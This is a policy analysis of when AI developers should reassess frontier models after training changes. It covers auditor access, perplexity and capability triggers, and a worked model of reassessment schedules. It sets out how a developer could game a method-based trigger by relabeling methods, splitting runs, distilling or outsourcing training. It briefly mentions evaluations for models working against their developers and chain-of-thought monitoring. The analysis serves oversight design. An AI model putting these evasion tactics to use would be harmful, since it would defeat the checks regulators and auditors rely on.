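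### How much auditors are allowed to see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should have secure access to training processes, compute allocation, governance records and staff, with more access when their conclusions need to be more certain. It defines four AI Assurance Levels. The first corresponds to the best current practice. At the second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more private information and rely less on what the company tells them. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper considers the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

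For a method trigger, the second level would probably catch an honest mistake in the register if the auditor could sample grader inputs. Proving that a company had not hidden a run would require something close to the fourth level.

Brundage and colleagues also want every audit finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to expire when an important one no longer holds. This resembles the aviation test of certification assumptions, and the configuration history would show an auditor when a new kind of grader had made an assumption false. They also recommend extra reviews after major changes, but their examples are new releases and serious incidents, and a company can try a new method internally without either.

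Charnock and colleagues focus on dangerous-capability evaluations and divide access into what evaluators can do with the model, what they know about it, and how long they have. At the lowest of their three levels, evaluators can question the model but see little information about it. At the highest, they can examine and fine-tune its weights and receive comprehensive information. Checking whether the training method changed depends mainly on the information, because an evaluator could have full access to the weights and still not know which training environments produced them.

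The paper suggests that the lowest level might suit a minor update to an existing model, and the higher ones a large jump in capability. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it is circular when the question is whether an update was minor. If the developer wrongly believes that a new form of RL changed little, the evaluators will get the least information about it. Evaluators would also have little time to read training configurations. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

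In September 2026, Anthropic promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explained that these evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, watch models develop during training and follow the decisions behind them. Such access would be close to ideal for noticing a change of method early. Anthropic admitted that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

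Anthropic began giving a METR team this kind of access in October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team's six members received company hardware, a workspace and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Anthropic can't veto publication of the team's risk analysis. METR's earlier study of the speed of research was separate, so its heavy redactions don't necessarily indicate how much the embedded team will be able to publish.

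OpenAI announced its first four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Depending on the assessment, they can see checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, as ITPro reported. This covers several of the records in the table above, but each assessor has a narrower task:

- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run, using checkpoints, the model's attempts and monitoring records.
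- Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. One of the claims it will test is that training did not reward models for working against their developers, and it will receive relevant training data and records of interventions in training.
- Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations.
- Goodfire will analyse models' internal activity to monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

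Apollo's question about training is the closest of these to an audit of method. METR's access may be less useful for this purpose than it sounds, because someone who studies one run in detail can learn how it worked but needs comparable records of an earlier run to know whether the method changed. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, none of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. A promise to reassess after a new method would be one of those commitments.

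Assessors also have less access than employees. They can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Slack access may matter more for checking whether a method changed than for most questions, because engineers are likely to mention a new grader in a chat long before anyone enters it in a register.

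According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR's October proposal for assessing unreleased models recommended access to code and infrastructure, including training code, comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI acknowledged that the agreed scope was narrower than METR's proposal.

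Even with full access, an auditor would have a lot of material to read. When two METR staff and a third researcher investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had six days on site and gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. An auditor faced with millions of training attempts would also have to rely on AI agents, or examine only a small sample.

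Control over what evaluators publish is also disputed. Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over evaluators' reports as late as 5 October, according to unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions and what they published, but that it kept a right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information. When a method change is meant to trigger reassessment, the public may not need details of the method. An auditor could report only the date of the change and whether the company reassessed the model.

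These arrangements are voluntary, so the companies choose the auditors and negotiate the terms. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits, which makes it harder for a company to refuse. But the requirement helps outsiders check whether a training method changed only if the audits cover training records as well as published policies and test results.

Employees are the remaining source of information, and they may be the only source for an unrecorded change. An engineer who knows that a grader changed can tell an auditor which file to open. Under Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes, Apollo can't publish something it learned from a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The configuration history would be especially valuable then, because Apollo could use it to establish the change independently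 and publish the finding.

Staff also have to feel safe speaking. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

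California's SB 53 protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, mainly those whose jobs involve managing serious safety incidents. An engineer who builds RL environments might not qualify, and a new grader is rarely an obvious danger in itself. A company could make reporting easier by stating, in the safety framework it publishes under that law, that a change of training method requires reassessment. Skipping a reassessment would then breach the framework, and an employee could report it without showing that the new method was dangerous.

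## How the trigger could be gamed

A method trigger depends on the developer to report that its training has changed. The developer knows more about the change than anyone else, decides whether it counts as a new method, and faces a delay if it does.

A company can test too little without being dishonest. It pays the whole cost of a reassessment but would bear only part of the harm from a dangerous change it missed. Suppose a reassessment costs $20 million, and skipping it carries a 1% chance of $10 billion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million, five times the cost of the reassessment. If the company expects to bear a tenth of the harm, its expected loss is $10 million, so it saves money by skipping the reassessment.

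A leading company with plenty of testers might instead favour a broad definition of a new method, because it could hinder competitors. When OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to strengthen an AI safety law that it had lobbied against a year earlier, one expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might partly be meant to prevent a catastrophe but could also hinder competitors.

There appears to be no documented case of an AI developer disguising a change of training method to avoid an assessment. That is weak evidence of good behaviour, because few developers have had such a rule to evade, and outsiders would probably not notice successful evasion. Most research on gaming concerns compute rules and describes possible tactics rather than observed cases.

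### Calling a new method an old one

The simplest way to game the trigger is to describe a new method as an extension of an old one, which exploits vague words such as "significant", "major" or "a different kind". Under the sample clause, a developer that replaces an automatic answer-checker with an AI grader could truthfully say that both are RL and both score answers, then argue that the signal is therefore the same. Boeing similarly presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system.

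Developers already classify their own models. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without the safety report that usually accompanies its models, and a spokesperson said it "is not a frontier model", according to a TechCrunch report carried by AllSides (2025). OpenAI also said GPT-4.1 outperformed some of its existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming. The classification may well have been right, but outsiders had no safety report to check it against.

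A more serious dispute arose in February 2026. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous". It said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and it explained this in the safety report released with the model. It also said it had no definitive way to measure such independence and relied on proxy tests.

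This is only an allegation. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and the state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. The dispute was also about safeguards, not the timing of a test. But a method trigger would have the same weakness if a developer could decide what an unclear term meant after finishing the model.

The best remedy is to treat an unclear change as new unless someone outside the training team agrees before the run that it isn't. The developer then gains nothing from vague wording, but there will be more unnecessary testing. For the company with 50 runs a year, the broad definition required 40 assessments instead of 6, and a strong presumption could require nearly as many as the broad definition. The company could reduce the number by recording each decision and applying it to later runs of the same kind.

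### Splitting a change into small steps

A developer can also get around any rule that judges each run separately by splitting a large change into small ones. Suppose a reassessment is due when RL compute passes 10% of pretraining compute, and the developer does three successive runs of 9% each. No single run passes the limit, although total RL compute reaches 27% of pretraining compute. A rule based on cumulative RL compute would trigger a reassessment about a ninth of the way through the second run.

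Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, recommend a cumulative count for laws based on training compute. They would include fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute "in one instance or in the aggregate". They derived this from the smallest improvement that researchers could reliably detect. In published experiments, prediction error varied by about 1% through chance, so they looked for a 2% fall. In those experiments error fell roughly as compute to the power 0.15, so the necessary increase is

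*0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144*,

or 14.4%, which they rounded up.

That calculation applies to more of the same training, but a new method can achieve far more with less compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that the reasoning training for o1 probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. o1 could therefore have escaped reassessment under either limit, even if its developer had counted cumulative compute honestly.

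A developer could also choose the measure that gives the lowest ratio of RL to pretraining. For R1-Zero, Epoch AI puts the ratio at 20% in compute, while DeepSeek's chip-hours give 3.6%. A developer could also lower the ratio by doing more pretraining. With 100 units of RL and 900 of pretraining, the ratio is 11.1%, and another 110 units of pretraining would bring it down to 9.9%. The rule can easily prevent both by specifying the unit and fixing the pretraining figure when the count starts.

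The sample clause has similar gaps. It exempts runs that use less than 0.1% of pretraining compute if the developer won't deploy the result. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, 37 runs just under that limit could together use as much RL compute as R1-Zero did. Limiting the total compute of exempt runs would close this gap. The clause also measures task length by the median, so a developer could use 1,000-action tasks for 40% of training and 20-action tasks for the rest without raising the median above 20. Checking the longest tenth of tasks would prevent this.

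A cumulative count has to follow the weights from one checkpoint to the next, because otherwise the developer could reset it by renaming the model. Cumulative counting will also require reassessments after a lot of harmless work. For example, a team that adds routine RL equal to 1% of pretraining compute each week would pass a 10% limit in the eleventh week.

Random inspection works particularly well against splitting. An inspector who examines a fifth of the runs classified as routine has a 20% chance of finding one misclassified run. If the developer splits the change across five runs, the chance of finding at least one is

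*1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%*.

This is more expensive than counting compute, because specialists have to read the training records.

### Moving the change to another model

A rule that applies only to the model a company is about to deploy can miss training methods used on other models. A developer could try a new kind of RL on a small experimental model, then fine-tune its main model on the small model's outputs, which is called distillation. The sample clause doesn't cover distillation, so the main model would not need a reassessment.

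Pistillo and Villalobos describe how a company could train an "incognito" model above a legal compute limit, never launch it, and sell a smaller model distilled from it that stays below the limit. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) uses the term "distillation loophole" for counting the compute used to train the student model but not the teacher. It argues that the Frontier Model Forum's recommendations for counting compute allow this.

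Distillation can transfer much of a teacher model's ability to a student. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. A student can also surpass its teacher. In an experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, an RL agent that learned from several specialised teachers needed about a tenth of the steps to match an agent trained from scratch, and its final performance was 42% better. It is uncertain how well this would work with frontier language models.

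An investigator would struggle to prove that a company had distilled a model to avoid a test, because companies also distill models to get smaller ones that are faster and cheaper to run. Meta, for example, trained its smaller Llama 4 models partly from a larger one called Behemoth. A rule that ignores intent is better. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that compute laws cover any student model whose teacher exceeded the limit, even if the company never released the teacher. A method trigger could likewise treat the student as having received all the training methods used on its teacher.

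This remedy requires the developer to trace where its training material came from. Web text now includes the outputs of many models, and developers also use models to write training tasks, answers and grading instructions. A strict rule would therefore treat almost every model as a student of almost every other. The rule would have to cover only material the developer deliberately generated or collected from another model, perhaps above a minimum amount, and a developer could then stay just below that minimum.

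### Moving the gain outside the developer's training

A developer could avoid a trigger tied to training by improving a model with more inference compute or better software instead. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per request can replace roughly a hundredfold increase in training compute. The gains usually level off after that, except in mathematics and coding. Mint's *Explained* reports that perplexity has a similar limitation. OpenAI's Pachocki concedes that perplexity does not fall when a model reasons before answering, even though the model's capability rises drastically.

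Avoiding a reassessment this way would make every answer far more expensive, and Pistillo and Villalobos think it may not be economical. It could still make sense for a few valuable tasks inside the company, where the cost per answer matters less. The remedy is to require light tests whenever the developer gives a model new tools or a much larger inference budget. But companies change the software around their models constantly, so this requirement would need a threshold, such as a tenfold increase in budget. Smaller changes would have to wait for the backstop reassessment, which could come up to six months later.

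A developer could also try to avoid the trigger by hiring another firm to do the training. The sample clause begins "Before each training run, the developer will", so it might not cover a contractor's runs. According to Fortune, SB 53 requires companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, so a small independent contractor might have no framework to breach.

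To close this gap, the rule should apply to the model regardless of who trained it. The developer would have to compare the model's full training history with that of the last model it assessed, and treat any undocumented training as new. Much of the burden would fall on suppliers, who might have to reveal their methods to a customer that could become a competitor. An auditor could examine the records instead. This would be harder for developers that build on openly released models, because the original developer may never have documented all of the training.

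### Choosing the date or changing the rule

A developer could complete an assessment with the old method and start using the new one the next day. If it reports the new method honestly, it gains nothing, because the trigger requires another assessment. If it misclassifies the method, the next test is the six-month backstop, and switching right after an assessment gives it the full six months instead of the three it would get on average. This timing may be fairly easy to arrange even when outsiders do the testing. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can substantially influence the timing and scope of outside assessments.

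One surprise assessment at a random date in each six-month period would bring the average wait back to three months. But it would double the number of scheduled assessments, and some would come just before a release. A light surprise test would take less work, but it might miss a skill that only experts could bring out.

A company can also narrow its definition of a new method shortly before a run. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 basically lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it. So changing the definition would be safer for the company than misclassifying a run. The rule could keep a narrower definition from taking effect until after the next full assessment, but the company would then have to keep a bad definition for up to six months.

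### Why compute is harder to disguise

Developers can game compute rules too. Under a 4x interval, a company can stop training at 3.9x and release the model without a reassessment. But Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute is relatively hard to circumvent because a developer that uses less of it generally gets a less capable model. Relabeling the training method, by contrast, does not make the model less capable.

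Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pretraining compute, partly because developers fine-tune models so often that recounting compute each time would be impractical. This makes the count simpler but leaves out post-training, where new methods have raised capability with the least compute.

Splitting compute between runs is also easier to detect. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) compares it to dividing a large bank transaction into small ones to avoid a reporting requirement. A developer might run the parts in sequence, spread them across several cloud accounts, or disguise them as other work, such as weather simulation. The paper proposes that cloud providers add up all of a customer's jobs that might be training. For a legal limit of 10^26 operations, it suggests examining jobs of about 10^24 operations or more. If a developer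 split a run of 10^26 operations into 50 equal parts, each part would use 2 × 10^24 operations, so it would be included in the total. Disguising a job doesn't help much, because fake activity can only add to the compute and network traffic that the provider sees.

Seferis and Fist support this by reasoning through scenarios, not by testing it on real frontier training. They assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can handle such training, and that these providers identify their customers and share records. They also accept false alarms as a drawback. The method would fail if developers learned to train frontier models at separate sites with almost no communication between them. Researchers have reduced communication about 500-fold, but only for models with up to a billion parameters. A developer that owns its data centres would also have to report on itself.

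The EU's Joint Research Centre treats verifying declared compute and checking for undeclared runs as separate tasks. An auditor of training methods has to do both and also look for runs where the developer declared the right amount of compute but misreported the training method, which a count of chip-hours can't reveal.

### Penalties

Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review. If fines are the only deterrent, misclassifying a run pays unless

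*q × F > D*,

where *q* is the chance of detection, *F* the fine and *D* what the company saves by avoiding the delay. If it saves $20 million and has a 25% chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $80 million. Damage to the company's reputation would add to the deterrent. So would whistleblowers, whose legal fees the law covers if they win, because they raise *q*.

Heavy fines can also discourage honest record-keeping, because engineers will learn not to write down doubts that could later prove a violation. The rule should therefore punish concealment and false records much more severely than a mistaken classification that staff explained at the time.

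### Too many reports, and too little safety work

If misclassification carries a heavy penalty and over-reporting carries none, staff will report everything. Suppose a company reports all 50 of its training runs as possible method changes, 3 of them matter, and reviewers have time to examine 10 closely. If the reviewers choose at random, they have about an even chance of missing all three. A company could also over-report deliberately, so that reviewers overlook a change it wants to hide.

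A broad public rule would have the same problem on a larger scale. Pistillo and Villalobos oppose counting all fine-tuning towards compute thresholds, partly because fine-tuning is too common for regulators to track. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama.

Developers could rank their notices by expected capability gain, and reviewers could examine the highest-ranked ones and a random sample of the rest. The ranking gives developers some influence over what reviewers see, so the sample has to be large enough to make a false ranking risky.

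The trigger could also discourage teams from adopting safer methods. For example, a team might have a new reward model that is better at detecting deception than its current one. If switching would require a two-week assessment, a team with a deadline may keep the old one. There seems to be no evidence on how often this would happen.

Exempting safety work would create another loophole, because the same techniques can make a model both safer and more capable. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions, for example, also brings out abilities it already had. A better option would be to move safety changes to the front of the queue, start with tests of behaviour and a light check of dangerous skills, and run the full assessment only if those results are surprising. Other projects would then wait longer, and some teams would call their work safety research to be assessed sooner, but their models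 would still be tested, unlike under an exemption.

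## Comparing the schedules when growth is uneven

Most ways of gaming a method trigger depend on how a developer describes its training. A capability trigger, the third way to decide when to reassess, avoids this problem because it is based on measuring what the model can do, regardless of how it learned.

### Capability triggers

The developer chooses a measurement it can repeat often and sets a score that triggers a full reassessment. Suppose a model needs stronger safeguards once it succeeds at 60% of the tasks in a hacking test. The developer might set the trigger at 45%, run an automated version of the test on every checkpoint, and bring in experts when a checkpoint reaches that score. OpenAI already does something similar, using automated evaluations with preset pass marks.

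A capability trigger covers every cause of a higher score, including more compute, a new kind of RL, distillation and better data. A developer can't avoid a test by splitting a training run into ten parts or calling it routine, and an auditor with access to the model can repeat the measurement.

The main disadvantage is that the trigger fires only after the model has gained the ability. It also detects only the abilities the test measures, so it would miss a model that became much better at planning biological attacks while its hacking score stayed the same. Tests with few tasks are also noisy. On a test of 200 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 48% would still score below 45% nearly one time in five.

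### Perplexity

A company can try to cover more skills by using a very general measurement. The leading candidate is perplexity, which expresses how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to the token that actually comes next at position *i*, its perplexity over *N* tokens is

*exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)*.

Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The average of −ln *pᵢ* is about 1.39. This is the log-perplexity, the same quantity as the prediction error in the scaling curves, and lower is better. Exponentiating it gives a perplexity of 4, which means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

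*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports the company's own log-perplexity figures of about 0.99 for the base model of GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for that of GPT-4. Below 0.8, models became much better at cybersecurity and mathematics, and one at about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems. In natural logarithms, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 takes perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1, so small differences in perplexity can accompany very large differences in what a model can do.

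Perplexity has an advantage for scheduling because developers can measure it throughout pretraining and extend the curve to estimate when a run will pass a given value, which would give testers some notice. But they can't tell from the curve which abilities will appear at that value. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70 and says he doesn't know what they will be.

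### OpenAI's November 2026 proposal

In an essay published on 22 November, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until the ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. One example he gave of a milestone was a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted that he did not set a first limit or a date.

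On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expanded this into a broader proposal, the Turkish broadcaster A News reported. OpenAI wants developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each in a series of capability thresholds. It considers perplexity, "used alongside other evaluations", the most promising basis for setting the thresholds. For the first one, it would judge developers mainly on how well their models can be monitored, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. According to the Greek outlet Infocom, the proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

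These thresholds are meant to hold back development, which demands more of a developer than retesting does. A developer could use the same measurement to schedule reassessments, but the weaknesses Pachocki concedes would matter there too.

The first is that scores are hard to compare between companies, which use different test data and training data and divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model cuts a 100-byte passage into 25 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.8, while another cuts it into 20 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 1.0. The total error is 20 in both cases, so the models predict the passage equally well, but the gap in their scores is almost as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and the model that solved open problems. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested reporting bits per byte, which removes this effect by dividing the total error by the length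 of the text. According to thezvi, Microsoft also tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's data with OpenAI's tokeniser and got 0.819, a directly comparable figure. Most companies don't have access to that data.

This is a smaller problem for reassessment, since a developer needs to compare a model only with its own predecessors. But the choice of text still matters. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* says that OpenAI measures perplexity on a fixed, held-out snapshot of company code. Infocom, citing TechCrunch, notes that outsiders can't verify the figures. Code is also a narrow sample, so a model could improve at biology without predicting OpenAI's software any better. Pachocki himself calls code prediction a poor proxy for the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

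Perplexity does not capture the gains from longer reasoning, which is the most serious admitted limitation for a developer that changes its training method. A trigger based only on perplexity would not have prompted a reassessment of R1-Zero.

Nobody knows the lowest possible perplexity either. Some text is unpredictable, so the error can't fall to zero. Suppose the floor on OpenAI's data were 0.60. Going from 0.99 to 0.91 would have removed about 21% of the avoidable error, while going from 0.76 to 0.69, a slightly smaller step, would remove about 44%. A developer that reassessed its models after every fall of 0.08 would then remove a larger share of the remaining avoidable error between successive tests.

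Other critics doubt that perplexity is the right measure. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that perplexity does not always favour the more accurate of two models, because it also depends on their confidence. Suppose one model answers 8 of 10 yes-or-no questions correctly and is 98% sure of every answer, while another gets 7 right and is 70% sure of each. The first has a perplexity of about 2.2 and the second about 1.8. Lower is better, so the less accurate model gets the better score. PYMNTS reports a similar objection from Google DeepMind researchers, who say a low score doesn't prove accuracy.

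*Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, contains an older complaint that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on a standard collection of text. This complaint seems too strong if it means that prediction and ability are unrelated. In a more careful version, thezvi accepts that perplexity and ability have improved together, but asks how much of that is just because everything about these models improves over time.

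Anthropic has said it prefers capability evaluations but has not named a specific alternative measure, according to thezvi. Its chief executive took a different approach in the legislative plan he published hours before OpenAI's proposal. La Notizia's *Superintelligenza, OpenAI chiede limiti alle capacità dell'IA* describes the plan as combining mandatory risk assessments with the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, so part of it depends on the calendar.

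### A model with invented numbers

A simple calculation can show how the schedules compare when some growth is steady and some comes in jumps. All of its numbers are invented:

- The model's capability rises steadily by 10 points a year.
- The developer changes its training method once a year on average, at random times. The number of changes follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of *n* changes in *t* years is *e^(−t) × tⁿ ÷ n!*.
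- Each change immediately adds a jump. The jumps average 6 points and follow an exponential distribution, so the chance that one exceeds *x* points is *e^(−x/6)*.
- The safety margin is 8 points. Each assessment restores all of it, because the developer adds whatever safeguards the result calls for.

Capability therefore grows by an average of 16 points a year, and jumps account for 37.5% of that growth. The average jump is close to the gain of about 7 points that three companies made on Epoch AI's index with their first reasoning models, but nobody has measured a safety margin on that index.

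The calculation assumes that assessments take no time. It also assumes that when a method trigger fires, the developer tests the model throughout the change and so assesses any jump past the margin as it happens. Both assumptions are optimistic, and the second particularly favours the method trigger.

When a developer assesses its model every six months, steady growth between assessments uses 5 points of the 8-point margin. The model crosses the margin if the jumps in that period add up to more than 3 points.

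| Method changes in six months | Chance of that number | Chance that the jumps exceed 3 points | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.3% | 60.7% | 18.4% |
| 2 | 7.6% | 91.0% | 6.9% |
| 3 or more | 1.4% | about 99% | 1.4% |

The total is about 27% per period. At two periods a year, the model crosses the margin about once every two years before anyone has assessed it at that level.

Adding a method trigger that fires on 80% of changes reduces the rate of unassessed jumps from 1 to 0.2 a year. The same calculation then gives about 6%. This is an upper limit, because each triggered assessment also restores the margin partway through the period. If the six-month clock restarts after every assessment, the exact figure is 4.7%.

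With the method trigger alone, nothing limits the steady growth, which uses up the whole margin in

*8 ÷ 10 = 0.8 years*.

The trigger fires 0.8 times a year on average, so the chance that it doesn't fire at all in that time is

*e^(−0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 53%*.

Jumps that the trigger misses raise the chance of crossing the margin before the next assessment to about 55%.

### How often, how long and at what cost

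The periods differ in length, so the chance per period isn't enough to compare the schedules fairly. The next table adds the number of assessments, the number of unassessed crossings a year, and the average days a year the model spends past the margin before an assessment. The method trigger fires on 80% of changes and never gives a false alarm.

| Schedule | Assessments a year | Chance of crossing before the next one | Crossings a year | Days a year past the margin |
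|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every six months | 2.0 | 27% | 0.53 | 40 |
| Every three months | 4.0 | 10% | 0.39 | 16 |
| Every month | 12.0 | 2.5% | 0.31 | 4 |
| Method trigger alone | 0.8 | 55% | 0.44 | 200 |
| Method trigger, six-month backstop | 2.4 | 4.7% | 0.11 | 8 |
| Method trigger, three-month backstop | 4.4 | 1.8% | 0.08 | 3 |
| Capability trigger at 5 points | 2.4 | 17% | 0.40 | 0 |
| Capability trigger at 5 points, plus method trigger | 2.5 | 3% | 0.08 | 0 |

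Testing more often on a fixed schedule shortens the time a model spends past the margin but reduces the number of crossings much less. About 26% of jumps are larger than 8 points, so they cross the margin even if the developer assessed the model the day before. Under these assumptions, no fixed schedule can reduce crossings below about 0.26 a year. Whether the remaining crossings matter depends on how quickly harm could follow. A month past the margin may be tolerable for a model that only a few monitored employees use, but not for one whose weights anyone can download.

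Adding the method trigger to a six-month schedule requires 0.43 more assessments a year and prevents 0.42 crossings, or about one extra assessment per crossing prevented. Moving from six months to three requires two more assessments a year and prevents 0.14 crossings, or about 14 extra assessments per crossing prevented. These figures are the best case for the method trigger because they include no false alarms.

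In the row for the method trigger alone, crossings happen less often than with six-monthly tests, but each lasts much longer, and the model is past its margin more than half the time. The comparison therefore needs to include time past the margin as well as the number of crossings.

The table assumes that capability is measured perfectly and continuously for the capability trigger. The trigger fires when capability has grown 5 points since the last assessment, so steady growth never takes the model past 8. A jump can still take it from below 5 to above 8 before anyone can react, but the developer learns of this at once, so the last column is zero. With monthly checks, the model would spend roughly six days a year past the margin.

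If the measurement registers only the steady growth, as perplexity before post-training might, the trigger fires every six months, each time that growth reaches 5 points. It then requires the same assessments as the six-month calendar and leaves the same 27% chance of a crossing, with the added work of agreeing on a metric. Including other evaluations, as OpenAI proposes, would help to the extent that they measure what post-training adds.

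### When the assumptions change

The 80% catch rate is a guess, and nobody has measured one for real training. With a six-month backstop, even a fairly poor trigger lowers the upper limit on the chance of a crossing, which falls almost linearly as the catch rate rises. The limit is 27% if the trigger never fires, 22% if it fires on a fifth of the changes, 14% if it fires on half and zero if it fires on all of them.

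The calculation also assumes that missed changes are the same size as the ones that fire the trigger. The trigger would work better than calculated if unfamiliar methods produce the biggest jumps and are also the easiest to recognise, and worse if developers misclassify the runs from which they expect the most.

Each false alarm requires an extra assessment when nothing important has changed. The assessment still restores the margin, so it works like an additional test scheduled at a random time.

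| False alarms a year | Assessments a year | Crossings a year | Extra assessments per crossing avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 0.10 | 4 |
| 8 | 8.9 | 0.08 | 15 |

The last column compares each case with a six-month schedule that has no trigger. At eight false alarms a year, each assessment prevents about as many crossings as it would if the developer halved the interval instead. The trigger still reduces crossings to a level that a fixed schedule can't reach, but many companies would refuse to run that many assessments. The broad definition considered earlier, with its 40 assessments a year, would be far past the point where the two approaches prevent equal numbers of crossings per assessment.

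The share of growth that comes in jumps makes the most difference. The next table shows the chance that the model crosses the margin before the next assessment, depending on how much of the growth is steady. Total growth stays at 16 points a year and the average jump at 6 points.

| Share of growth from jumps | Every six months | Six months plus method trigger (at most) | Method trigger alone |
|---|---|---|---|
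| None | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 11% | 2% | 89% |
| 37.5% | 27% | 6% | 55% |
| 70% | 34% | 7% | 17% |
| All | 37% | 7% | 7% |

If all growth is steady, a six-month schedule is just sufficient, because capability rises by exactly 8 points between assessments. A method trigger would never fire, so it would add nothing to the schedule and, used alone, would lead to no assessments. The fixed schedule is the obvious choice because it takes few resources and is easy to check.

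At the other extreme, the method trigger does about as well alone as with a backstop, and it requires only 2.1 assessments a year instead of 3.3. A developer that knew its models improved only when it changed method could drop the calendar backstop.

Real progress probably falls between these extremes, though Epoch's index doesn't show how much of it came from new methods. Between the extremes, the combined rule crosses the margin less often than either rule alone.

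### What control theory says about triggers

Engineers have studied a similar choice for decades. A controller that keeps a machine near its target can measure the machine at fixed times (periodic sampling) or only when the machine has drifted by a set amount (event-based sampling). *Comparison of Riemann and Lebesque sampling for first order stochastic systems* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 2002) shows that event-based sampling performed better for some simple systems.

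*Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 1999) derives the often-quoted threefold advantage of event-based over periodic sampling. The result is for a quantity that wanders randomly from a target of zero. The controller returns the quantity to zero each time it acts. Between resets, the quantity's variance grows by one per unit of time, so the expected squared error at time *t* after a reset is *t*.

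If the controller resets the quantity at intervals of *h*, the average squared error is

*(1/h) × ∫₀ʰ t dt = h/2*.

If it waits until the quantity reaches *d* or −*d*, the average time between resets is *d²*. The quantity then spends much of its time near zero. Its probability density is a triangle that peaks at zero and falls to nothing at *d* and −*d*, which gives an average squared error of *d²/6*. For a fair comparison, the two controllers should act equally often on average, so *d²* = *h*. The ratio is then

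*(h/2) ÷ (h/6) = 3*.

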